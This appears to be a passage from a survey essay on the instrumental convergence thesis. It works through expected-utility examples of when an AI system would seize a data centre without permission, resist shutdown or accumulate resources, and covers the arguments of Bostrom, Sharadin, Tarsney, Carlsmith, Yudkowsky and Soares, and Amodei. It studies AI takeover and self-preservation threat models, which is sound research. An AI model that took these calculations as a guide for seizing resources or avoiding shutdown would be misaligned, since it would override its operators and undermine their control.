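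Alternatives can raise the threshold. If the system could ask its operators for time on the data centre, and this would give it a 75% chance of a cure, then the takeover would have to beat 0.75, and *q* would have to exceed about 0.81. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general rule that two actions are compared by the expected value of taking each from the same starting point and then continuing in the same way, with the costs of both included. The paper adds that an action can win such a comparison without being the best one available. A takeover with a 70% chance of success is better than doing nothing, at 0.66 against 0.6, but worse than asking, at 0.75.

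The threshold can be impossible to reach if the system objects to the means, as in Thorstad's bank robbery example. Suppose a cure is worth 1 to the system and taking over computers without permission is worth −0.35. Even an attempt that was certain to succeed would then be worth only 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55, less than the 0.6 the system gets by doing nothing.

The same arithmetic can favour the attempt. If failure had no consequences, so that the system kept its 60% chance, any prospect of success would make trying worthwhile. If its chance without the data centre were only 20%, with the other figures as before, it would do better to try whenever *q* exceeded 0.125, because it would have less to lose by failing. Tarsney similarly thinks that most expected-utility maximisers with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power would find it tempting, unless they already had very good prospects without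 it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

People can affect some of these numbers. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that whether an AI turns aggressive depends mainly on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with that of succeeding or failing at aggression. If we can't make AI systems robustly safe, he suggests, we might still reduce the risk by building systems whose demand for resources we could easily satisfy, and by committing ourselves to narrow the gap between what they gain from cooperation and from successful aggression. In the example, an offer that raised the system's chance without a takeover from 0.6 to 0.85 would raise the threshold from 0.625 to about 0.94, making an attempt to seize the data centre a bad bet even though the data centre would still be useful to the system.

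### Does greater capability lower the costs?

Some people accept all this about humans but doubt that it applies to a superintelligence. Gallow has heard people argue in conversation that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources, technology and cognitive enhancements much more easily than we can, and so would be more willing to pursue them. For example, he might try to become a billionaire himself if it took only an afternoon.

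Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want. Saying that the costs are low for Sia therefore assumes something about Sia's desires, and anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of doing that without evidence. In another of his examples, Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to develop advanced technology, however briefly, would be a cost to Sia unless the technology saved more time than it took to develop.

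I find this answer convincing for some drawbacks but not others. How much an agent minds taking something without permission depends on its desires, and being cleverer doesn't necessarily make it mind less. But its chance of succeeding depends on its skill and on the world. In the worked example, a more capable system might have an 80% chance of taking over the data centre, compared with 50% for a weaker one. That difference would make the attempt rational even if both systems wanted the same things.

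Greater capability could also help the system to manage without the data centre. If it raised the chance of a cure with the existing computers to 80%, and the other two figures stayed the same, the system would need *q* to be above 0.875, so an 80% chance of a successful takeover would no longer be enough. We therefore can't assume that agents become more likely to pursue a resource as they become more capable, because that depends on whether capability improves their chances of getting the resource more than it improves their prospects without it.

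Beyond this exchange, Gallow examines the claim about pursuit directly by asking what an agent with randomly chosen desires would probably do. Thorstad argues that neither of the two main arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit establishes it. One is based on AI systems with the wrong goals, and the other on mathematical theorems.

### What does it take to promote a goal?

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence*, thinks the argument has a problem at an earlier step. It needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and he argues that neither of the two main accounts in the philosophical literature supports it. He notes that philosophers have long used convergent reasons to support more benign conclusions. On one common reading of Kant, everyone has limited powers and will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, so everyone has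 a reason to want a world where people help one another. An AI that depended on its operators might have a similar reason to keep their goodwill, as well as a reason to seize their computers, and we cannot tell from Bostrom's statement which would be stronger.

Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument roughly as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals.
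2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So, almost whatever its goals are, a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise, which he calls promotionalism about instrumental reasons. If my umbrella is full of holes, opening it does not promote my goal of staying dry, so that goal gives me no reason to open it. He criticizes the second premise, which is about acting to acquire resources. Bostrom's claim about usefulness is about having them, so this reconstruction already includes the step from usefulness to pursuit.

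Bostrom's talk of increasing an agent's chances suggests that an action promotes a goal when it makes success more likely. This definition needs a baseline against which to compare the probability of success. Sharadin considers three baselines and finds a counterexample to each.

The baseline might be the chance of success if the agent does nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job that he will get only if he does nothing further. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would. Or the baseline might be the chance of success if the agent does not perform the action. Suppose an email to the head of department would secure Artie the job, but if he didn't send it, he would write to the dean, which would work just as well. Emailing the head of department then guarantees him the job, but his chances would have been the same if he hadn't.

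The last candidate is the chance of success just before the agent acts. Artie, now in the job, has a 95% chance of getting tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. He is conscientious and will very probably publish regularly, so his overall chance before he decides is about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75%, so it would count as working against tenure. Sharadin finds that absurd, since publishing sporadically is a far better way to get tenure than not publishing.

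His solution is to always name the alternative. One action *rather than another* promotes a goal if the first action makes the goal more likely than the second would. Publishing sporadically rather than not at all promotes tenure, but publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not. This solves all three problems, but it also means that instrumental reasons are always reasons to do one thing rather than another. Sharadin illustrates why this matters with a man called Brett who, almost whatever he wants, has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. That should worry us only if Brett is likely to face that choice.

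The claim about resources has several versions. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but a reason to do that is dangerous only when the agent has no other options. Sharadin suggests that we could prevent this situation by giving every agent a basic income. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous in many more situations, but he denies that almost every goal provides one. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class would do worse with extreme wealth. He concludes that no version of the claim is both true and dangerous.

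**Promotion as improving the fit.** On the other main account, an action promotes a goal when it brings the world closer to how the goal represents it. If Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which it has counted 99% of them fits the goal better than one in which it has counted half. On this account, unlike a purely probabilistic one, we can promote goals that we can't possibly achieve. Sharadin argues that extreme resources do not in themselves improve the fit unless the goal is partly about resources. For example, owning more computers does not in itself mean that Sia has counted more sand.

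### What a defender can say

The fit-based objection seems easier to answer. If an action could promote a goal only by making the world match it more closely, many ordinary means would promote nothing. Buying a plane ticket does not in itself make the world more like one in which the traveller has arrived, but the traveller plainly has a reason to buy it. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of the fit-based account usually combine it with probability in some way, but he thinks this only brings back the problem of naming the alternative.

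However, an account that combines probability and degree of fit gives the defender some support. The pi system can never finish calculating the decimals of pi, so more hardware cannot make finishing more likely. But more hardware can increase the expected number of digits, which depends on both probability and degree of fit, and an expected-utility maximiser of this kind would try to increase that number. On this account, having extreme rather than moderate resources does promote the pi system's goal, and a basic income would not change that. The defender can accept that reasons are always comparative, as choices between expected utilities are anyway, and say that the comparison often favours more resources.

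Sharadin replies that even if open-ended goals of this kind do make extreme resources worth pursuing, Bostrom's conclusion is about almost any goal. Bostrom would therefore have to show that most of the goals superintelligent agents might have are open-ended, and Sharadin sees no reason to believe that. A defender could argue instead that developers are especially likely to build systems with open-ended goals, but Sharadin replies that this gives up the claim to be neutral about what the agent wants.

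His other reply is that having resources is different from pursuing them, even for an agent with an open-ended goal. He would happily have many millions of dollars, but he would rather not pursue them. Extreme resources are usually harder to acquire than moderate ones, and the attempt can go wrong in worse ways. Similarly, in the worked example, the data centre is well worth having, but a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 0.625. This reply shows that an agent won't necessarily pursue what would be useful to it, but not that pursuit is usually irrational, because that depends on the odds, which may be good for some agents.

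Sharadin also suspects that any dangerous convergent reasons there are will be very weak. He may be right about an agent that wants a stick of gum, since a fortune would at most protect it against some unlikely mishap. But even a weak reason settles a choice when nothing weighs against it, which is why Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips keeps acquiring resources to check them.

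## How strong is the claim: a tendency, a likelihood or a near-certainty?

Writers who agree that AI systems will pursue convergent subgoals can disagree about how often. Omohundro wrote of tendencies, Bostrom wrote of what is likely for many agents, and some recent authors come close to claiming certainty. These claims are hard to rank by strength because three quantities can vary separately: the share of possible goals that favour a subgoal, the share of situations in which they favour it, and the probability that a given agent will pursue the subgoal when its goals favour it.

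Suppose an AI system might face ten kinds of situation. Each possible goal gives it sufficient reason to seize computers in exactly one of them, and the goals are split evenly across the ten. Then 100% of goals favour seizing computers in some situation, but only 10% do in any given situation. An author who writes that "almost any goal" favours seizing computers might mean that almost every goal does so in some situation, or that almost every goal does so in a given situation.

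The probability also grows with the number of situations a system meets. If a system had a 1% chance of seizing computers in each situation, independently of the others, its chance of doing so at least once in 100 situations would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Neither share is a probability that an agent will do something. If 90% of possible goals favour a subgoal, a particular agent has a 90% chance of having one of those goals only if the process that gave it its goals gives each possible goal roughly the weight it has in the count. Thorstad raises this objection to theorems that count goals, arguing that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

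### From tendencies to likelihoods

Omohundro expects the drives he describes to appear in advanced systems "of any design", but only as tendencies that designers might counteract. His claim gives no probability for the behaviour, because it leaves open how often designers will try to counteract these tendencies and how often they will succeed.

Bostrom's 2012 paper makes the claim at three strengths. In the abstract, Bostrom writes that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of goals "will pursue" similar intermediate goals. The introduction uses "likely" with "almost any" agent, and the formal statement uses "likely" with "many" agents, which is the weakest of the three claims. If companies ran a million AI agents and 10,000 of them pursued resources, that would be many agents but only 1% of the total. A later version of the statement, which Turner quotes in *On Avoiding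 Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, replaces "many intelligent agents" with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". This wording adds variety but still doesn't specify what proportion of agents the claim covers.

Later authors often restate only the claim about usefulness. Even strong wording about goals, such as Ngo and colleagues' "almost any final goal", doesn't specify how likely an agent is to do something.

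In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith writes that an agent with problematic objectives will generally have incentives, "other things equal", to gain and keep power. Such incentives can be outweighed, but his formal hypothesis sounds stronger. It holds that "in general and by default" we should expect an advanced system that plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives to fall short of full alignment with respect to power-seeking. But a system falls short if any physically possible input would lead it to seek power in ways its designers did not intend, even if it never receives that input. Carlsmith calls a system "practically" aligned if it behaves well on every input it will in fact receive.

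This makes the hypothesis easier to defend. Carlsmith points out that most people do not devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The example supports the view that nearly everyone would seek power in some circumstances, but it provides little evidence of how often people, or AI systems, get such easy opportunities.

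The hypothesis is empirical, so it could also turn out false. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and plans to send electricity to only one of two towns, against its designers' wishes, but never considers plans that involve seeking power. Training might produce such systems, since it will presumably penalise any power-seeking that supervisors can see. He doubts this would be easy, because the system would have to keep overlooking something its own model of the world would allow it to recognise. Still, he thinks this is one of the steps where the argument's abstractions are most likely to mislead, since "planning" in a loose sense may not be enough to predict power-seeking.

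### The case for near-certainty

The most confident statements come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that many dangerous strategies are useful for "the vast majority" of possible final goals. They argue that an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would prefer to share the universe with as few rivals as possible, and that this preference will arise in "just about any intelligence" that understands its surroundings well enough. They think convergence allows "relatively easy calls" about what such systems will do in practice.

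Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence is "likely" to converge on these strategies whatever its goals. They compare AIs with different goals to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom need to stop for fuel at some point. A driver who is only going round the corner doesn't need to stop, and a goal that a few resources can fully satisfy may be a similar exception. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for exceptions, stressing the "almost" in "almost any goal", because an AI that deeply cared about people is possible. They don't expect a race between developers to produce one.

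Part of their confidence seems to come from how many preferences they expect a superintelligence to have. They imagine one that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things". Such a system needs only one open-ended preference to have a use for more resources. If it has 100 preferences, each with an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. This weakens Sharadin's reply that nobody has shown most goals to be open-ended, because the argument doesn't require most goals to be open-ended.

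However, a system with more preferences is also more likely to have one that counts against taking the resources, as Thorstad's scruples count against robbing a bank. Yudkowsky and Soares largely set this possibility aside by describing a system that has no preference best fulfilled by today's humans being happy, alive and free. Their near-certainty therefore depends on a claim about which preferences training will produce, as well as on the usefulness of resources.

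*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the same view, reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. That is a probability for the argument's conclusion, and instrumental convergence is only one step toward it. But if extinction required four independent steps, each would need a probability of about 97% for all four to hold with a probability of 90%. Anyone who reaches such a figure by way of convergence therefore needs a very strong version of the thesis. *The Problem* uses milder wording for that step, arguing that almost any goal is more likely to succeed if the AI stays in operation, and that power, influence and resources further most AI goals.

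### Amodei's objection

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He describes the pessimists' argument as one about training. Developers train a model to achieve many goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the model learns either to want power or to reason about each task in a way that leads to it. It then treats the real world as one more task. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on training, because his agent can work out from its goal alone that resources would help.

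Amodei objects that the pessimists treat "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as definitive proof. He thinks that people who do not build AI systems every day greatly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about those systems turn out to be wrong. In his view, one of the most important hidden assumptions in the argument is that a model has a single, coherent, narrow goal and derives all its means from it. He takes Anthropic's research to suggest that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among them. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task as well as what to achieve.

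Yudkowsky and Soares say a superintelligence may have millions of preferences, so the point about a single goal does not apply to them. The point about means still does, because they assume that a superintelligence will choose whatever strategy serves its preferences best. Amodei's evidence comes from existing models, so it counts against their argument only to the extent that a superintelligence would resemble those models. Amodei himself expects models to stay coherent over longer tasks as they become more capable.

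Amodei denies that misalignment is inevitable or "even probable, from first principles", so he also disagrees with a pessimist who claims only a high probability from general reasoning. But he accepts a more moderate worry, that models develop many strange behaviours, some coherent and persistent, and some destructive. A model might conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat every other player, or it might pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction. Neither model would have worked out that power serves some further goal, so someone could share Amodei's worry and still think the instrumental convergence thesis is false.

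| Author | Goals or systems covered | Situations covered | Claim about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Sufficiently advanced systems of any design | Wherever nobody explicitly counteracts the tendency | A tendency is present |
| Bostrom, formal statement | A wide range of goals | A wide range | Likely for many agents |
| Bostrom, introductory sentence | Almost any goal | Not stated | Likely for almost any agent |
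| Carlsmith | Strategic planners with problematic objectives | At least one that is physically possible | To be expected in general and by default |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost any goal of a superintelligence | Its early existence on Earth, among humans | Likely whatever the goal, and fairly easy to predict |
| Amodei | Whatever motivations training produces | Not stated | A real risk, but not probable from first principles |

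### Tarsney's random agent

None of these authors defines "likely" or "almost any" exactly enough for a proof. Tarsney makes them exact enough by modelling an agent's situation as a decision tree. Some branch points are choices by the agent, and others are chance events with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice it might face, which can include choosing at random. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. The agent's present choice is between the smaller trees, or positions, that its actions lead to. An expected-utility maximiser picks the position whose best lottery has the highest expected utility.

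Suppose the three outcomes are a cancer cure, a record calculation of pi and a warehouse full of paperclips, and exactly one of them will happen. The triples below give their probabilities in that order. The agent might acquire nothing, a laboratory useful only for finding the cure, or computers useful for anything.

| Position | Lotteries the agent can choose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
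| Laboratory | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) or (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Computers | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |

The agent can also obtain any mixture of a row's lotteries by choosing among them at random. For instance, choosing each of the three computer lotteries with probability 1/3 gives it (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) again.

Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals with a randomly generated utility function, which gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1. The probability distribution that generates it must meet three conditions. It must be *symmetric*, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely. Valuing the cure at 0.9 and the digits at 0.4, for example, is as likely as the reverse, with the paperclips unchanged. It must be *regular*, meaning that it gives some probability to every region of possible assignments that has any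 volume, so no kind of goal is ruled out in advance. And it must be *almost surely non-uniform*, meaning that there is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would in effect have no goals. Tarsney does not assume that the utilities are independent or that all values are equally likely.

A random agent is an expected-utility maximiser with a utility function of this kind, which chooses at random between options it values equally. Suppose it must choose between positions A and B, and some ranking places A above B. The ranking represents a convergent instrumental goal in one of three grades:

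- weak, if a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B;
- strict, if it is more likely to choose A than B;
- absolute, if it chooses A with probability 1.

The condition must hold for every pair that the ranking covers and for every distribution that is symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform. Strict convergence can be a very slight tendency, since a 50.1% chance of choosing A is enough. The grades measure the probability of the behaviour. The random utility function accounts for the share of goals. The share of situations depends on how many real choices the ranking covers.

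### Four ways of having more power

Tarsney's rankings all develop the idea that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. L(A) is the set of lotteries available in position A, ⊂ means "is part of, but not all of", and π is a relabelling that swaps outcomes.

| Ranking | A gives more power than B if | In words | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion (≻p1) | L(B) ⊂ L(A) | A offers every lottery that B does, and more | Strict, not absolute (Proposition 1) |
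| Interiority (≻p2) | L(B) lies in the interior of L(A) | A extends B's lotteries in every direction | Absolute (Proposition 2) |
| Permuted inclusion (≻p3) | π(L(B)) ⊂ L(A) for some π | Inclusion holds after a relabelling | Neither strict nor absolute (Proposition 3) |
| Permuted interiority (≻p4) | π(L(B)) lies in the interior of L(A) for some π | Interiority holds after a relabelling | Strict, not absolute (Proposition 4) |

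Inclusion and permuted inclusion also have looser versions, written ≽p1 and ≽p3, in which the two sets may be equal. These versions are weakly convergent (Propositions 1 and 3).

Having the laboratory ranks above having nothing because it keeps every lottery available without it and adds others. An agent gains from the laboratory only if it values the cure more than the average of the other two outcomes. Otherwise its best lottery is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is available with or without the laboratory, so it chooses between the two at random. If the utilities are independent and every value is equally likely, half of all random agents gain from the laboratory, and the chance that an agent chooses it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If nearly all agents care about just one outcome, only about a third gain and the chance is about 67%. If nearly all like two outcomes and dislike the third, the chance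 is about 83%. It is above 50% in each case, but how far above depends on the distribution of utilities.

Tarsney's proof of Proposition 1 generalises this reasoning. An agent never does worse in A, because its best lottery from B is still available there. For any lottery that only A offers, some utility functions rank it above everything in B. Small changes to those functions preserve this ranking, so the functions that produce it fill a region of positive volume, which has positive probability by regularity. Some agents therefore strictly prefer A, none strictly prefers B, and indifferent agents split evenly between the two.

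Having the computers ranks above having nothing by interiority, and here every random agent chooses the more powerful position. With three outcomes, all possible lotteries form a triangle, and having nothing is a single point in the middle. The laboratory adds a line from that point towards the cure, so it helps only agents that want to move in that direction. The computers add a smaller triangle around the point, so any agent whose utilities are not all equal can move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. An agent that values the three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 has an expected utility of 0.5 with nothing and 0.7 with the computers. The only exceptions are agents that value all outcomes equally, and a random agent has probability zero of being one of them.

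Such an agent would also take risks to get the computers. Suppose that trying to get them leads to the agent's worst outcome with probability *p* and otherwise succeeds. The agent with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 does better by trying if (1 − *p*) × 0.7 is greater than 0.5, so it would accept a risk of up to about 29%. An agent that is equally happy with two of the outcomes has less to gain, but it would still accept any risk below one in six. With mere inclusion, some agents would take a risk to reach the more powerful position, and no agent would take any risk to reach the less powerful one instead.

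Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely apply exactly. Tarsney therefore looks for a ranking that covers more cases. If we don't know what an agent wants, he reasons, our measure of its power shouldn't depend on which outcomes it can bring about. Being able to guarantee a cure should count as the same amount of power as being able to guarantee paperclips. The two permuted rankings follow from this principle.

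Permuted inclusion is too permissive. Suppose B offers only (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while A offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the cure with the digits, B's lottery becomes the first of A's, so A counts as more powerful. But an agent that prefers the cure to the digits will choose B, an agent with the opposite preference will choose A, and by symmetry the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery in A attracts only agents that would have chosen A without it.

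Permuted interiority rules out such cases by requiring some room on every side. Suppose B offers only (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and A offers a choice between (0.3, 0.55, 0.15), (0.15, 0.7, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.55, 0.3). After the same swap, B's lottery becomes (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which lies inside A's triangle. Every agent that prefers the digits to the cure chooses A. An agent that cares only about the cure chooses B, so convergence is not absolute. But an agent that values the cure at 1, the digits at 0.9 and the paperclips at 0 expects 0.78 from B and 0.795 from A, because A gives it a better chance of avoiding the paperclips. Because of agents like this one, which only slightly prefer the cure to the digits, more agents choose A than B.

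### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney uses the first two rankings to support several items on the older lists. If an agent could match the results of its own destruction by doing nothing, survival ranks above destruction on the inclusion ranking. Survival usually ranks higher on the interiority ranking too, unless the lottery that follows the agent's destruction lies on the boundary of what it could achieve alive.

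The exception on the boundary could matter in practice. A lottery that makes one outcome certain is a corner of the triangle, and so lies on the boundary. If the operators would certainly find the cure after shutting the agent down, an agent that wanted only the cure would gain nothing by surviving. The argument also assumes that being idle has the same effects as being absent. That might be false if, for example, the operators could use an idle system's computers for something else.

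The earlier example of a system choosing between two compounds shows how information can widen an agent's options. Exactly one compound works, and the system gives the first a 60% chance of being that one. Without a test, the system can make the probability of success anything from 40% to 60% by picking a compound or randomising between them. With a free and perfectly reliable test, it can achieve any probability from 0% to 100%. The test is therefore as useful to an agent that wants the trial to fail as to one that wants it to succeed. In general, free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries. Tarsney connects this with the statistician I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value.

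Money, energy and computers would fit interiority if they raised an agent's chance of success at anything it might attempt, as the computers do in the example. Tarsney considers this connection more tenuous than the other two. Many actual resources are probably more like the laboratory, which helps greatly with some goals and not at all with others.

### Are these results trivial?

The proofs of Propositions 1 and 2 are so short that the results are open to Gallow's charge of triviality. Proposition 3 supports Tarsney's reply that his rankings, which ignore the agent's ends, do not make power useful by definition. It shows that a random agent need not be any more likely to choose the position that permuted inclusion ranks higher, even though permuted inclusion seems a reasonable definition of having more power. If power were useful by definition, the agent would have to be more likely to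 choose that position.

Gallow is still partly right, though. An agent that gains power by inclusion or interiority keeps every lottery it had before, so these rankings apply only to choices in which gaining power requires no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that idealised results can still be informative. For example, Good's theorem concerns free information, and game theorists study games that repeat forever, although real information is almost never free and real games end.

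Proposition 4 gives a better answer, because it covers choices in which the agent has something to lose. In the last example, choosing A means giving up a 60% chance of the cure. But the conclusion is weaker. A random agent is more likely to choose A, but the margin may be tiny. Tarsney could not have avoided some weakening, since he also proves that no ranking of all possible positions is convergent even in the weak sense.

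Tarsney's framework therefore supports near-certainty only when an agent can expand its options in every direction while sacrificing nothing, or little enough. It supports a tendency in a wider class of cases, and no general prediction in the rest. Tarsney thinks a tendency would still be worrying, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". He would most like to know how often a random agent would seek power if it had only a limited chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off. To calculate that, someone would have to justify a specific distribution over utility functions, which he deliberately leaves open in his three conditions.

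## What must an agent be like for the thesis to apply to it?

Tarsney's random agent could want almost anything, but it always cares about outcomes, works out which actions lead to them, picks the option with the highest expected utility, and is certain that its goals will stay the same. Tarsney calls expected-utility maximisation "undeniably a substantive assumption". Informal versions of the thesis require less of the agent, though exactly what they require is seldom stated. Removing the conditions one at a time shows which of them each of the usual conclusions depends on.

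### Goals about the world, and reasoning about means

A spam filter only gives each message a score. It doesn't compare a future in which it sorts many messages with one in which it sorts none, so it has no reason to stop its owner from deleting it, even though one could describe it as having the goal of sorting messages correctly.

An ordinary chess program comes closer, because it searches skillfully for means to an end. However, it compares only positions on a board, and those positions don't represent whether the program is unplugged. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to guard its plug only because its utility function counts games won in the physical world. A system without goals about the world has no use for money or survival, however well it plans.

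The thesis does not require an agent to have anything like human psychology. Bostrom suggests that a motivation may need to be integrated with how a system makes decisions, so a sentence about paperclips stored in its memory would not be enough. But he allows that a system might steer towards a goal even if nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire.

Philosophers disagree about whether today's AI systems have goals in this sense. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that at least one of them takes talk of AI goals quite literally, and they cite Cappelen and Dever's argument that current language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Thorstad points out that many arguments for the thesis assume that AI agents are well modelled as having and optimising goals, which he thinks may not be obvious. In 2025, Tarsney took the middle position that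 a language model isn't particularly agentic on its own but can be part of a larger system that is. In such a system, a user supplies an objective, the model makes a plan, and software carries it out and feeds the results back. On this view, the same model could meet the condition in one product but not in another.

A goal leads to subgoals only if the system can reason from ends to means. Other processes can produce behaviour that looks like the result of such reasoning. A moth dodges bats because natural selection favoured moths that did, not because it has worked out that it must survive to reproduce. Training could similarly leave an AI system with a habit of holding on to resources. The difference would show when the resources stopped being useful, because a system that reasoned from its goal would then let them go, while one acting from habit might keep them.

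An agent could also be extremely intelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain, as Bostrom remarks. For example, a system might plan medical research brilliantly but never apply that skill to the question of who can switch it off.

### Seeing the means and being able to use them

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will want. If its designers are competent, we can ask what they meant it to want. If it was made by copying a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. If we know almost nothing about its final goals, we can still base predictions on convergent subgoals. He claims that this last method is more useful for more intelligent agents, because intelligence helps them recognise their instrumental reasons.

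It is easy to misread this as the claim that cleverer agents seek more power. Suppose that seizing computers would serve an agent's goals in 80% of the situations it meets, and that the agent judges each situation correctly with probability *a*. It seizes computers when it correctly sees that this would help and when it wrongly thinks so:

share of situations in which it seizes computers = 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.2 + 0.6*a*

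Suppose seizing computers would help in 80% of situations. An agent that guesses, and so judges correctly half the time (*a* = 0.5), seizes them in 50% of situations, and one that never errs seizes them in 80%. If seizing them would help in only 30% of situations, the share is 0.7 − 0.4*a*, which falls from 50% for the agent that guesses to 30% for the one that never errs. In both cases, intelligence brings the agent's conduct closer to what its reasons support, which is what Bostrom claims. Whether greater intelligence makes the agent seize computers more or less often depends on its goals and situation.

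To act on these reasons, an agent has to know certain facts about itself, such as that it runs on particular machines and that particular people can turn them off. It also needs the skill to act on that knowledge. An agent that knows the facts but lacks the skill may do best to wait, as in the earlier data centre example, where the takeover was too unlikely to succeed to be worth attempting.

Assessments of existing AI systems rely heavily on this condition. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that judgement for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment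 training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Those capabilities are growing quickly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

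None of these documents tests the instrumental convergence thesis, and a system that can complete long software tasks may still be unable to seize power. But if risk is low mainly because the models aren't capable enough, their good record so far is weak evidence about whether they meet the other conditions.

### Do capable agents have to be coherent?

An agent is coherent if its preferences are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them. The best-known argument that capable agents will be coherent starts from a trick called a money pump. Suppose a system prefers data centre A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay $1 to swap one for another it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and $1, and the system accepts. The trader then offers B for C and another $1, and finally A for B and a third dollar. The system has A again but is $3 poorer, and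 the trader can start over. No utility function fits these preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

The general argument has two steps. The first is that any agent whose choices do not maximise expected utility is open to some sure loss of this kind. The second is that training and other forms of optimisation penalise sure losses and so eliminate the tendencies that cause them. If both are true, sufficiently optimised agents will maximise expected utility. Tarsney, who traces the argument to Yudkowsky, is sceptical of it and cites criticisms by Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

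Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues against the first step, which people often support by citing theorems such as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's. Those theorems show that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if the preferences satisfy certain axioms. They do not show that an agent will lose anything by violating an axiom.

Thornley focuses on the axiom of completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose a system can't compare a cancer cure with a record calculation of pi. It prefers the cure plus $1 to the cure alone, but it still can't compare the cure plus $1 with the record. If it had been exactly indifferent between the cure and the record, the extra dollar would have made it prefer the cure. A trader could try to exploit this by offering the record in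 exchange for the cure plus $1, and then the cure alone in exchange for the record. The system has no preference against either trade, so it might accept both and lose the dollar.

Thornley proposes that the system never choose an option it likes strictly less than one it turned down earlier. After giving up the cure plus $1, the system refuses the plain cure and keeps the record. The trader gains nothing from the system, even though no utility function represents the system's preferences. Such preferences also matter for survival, because a system that had no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, even with a small bonus attached to either, would have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

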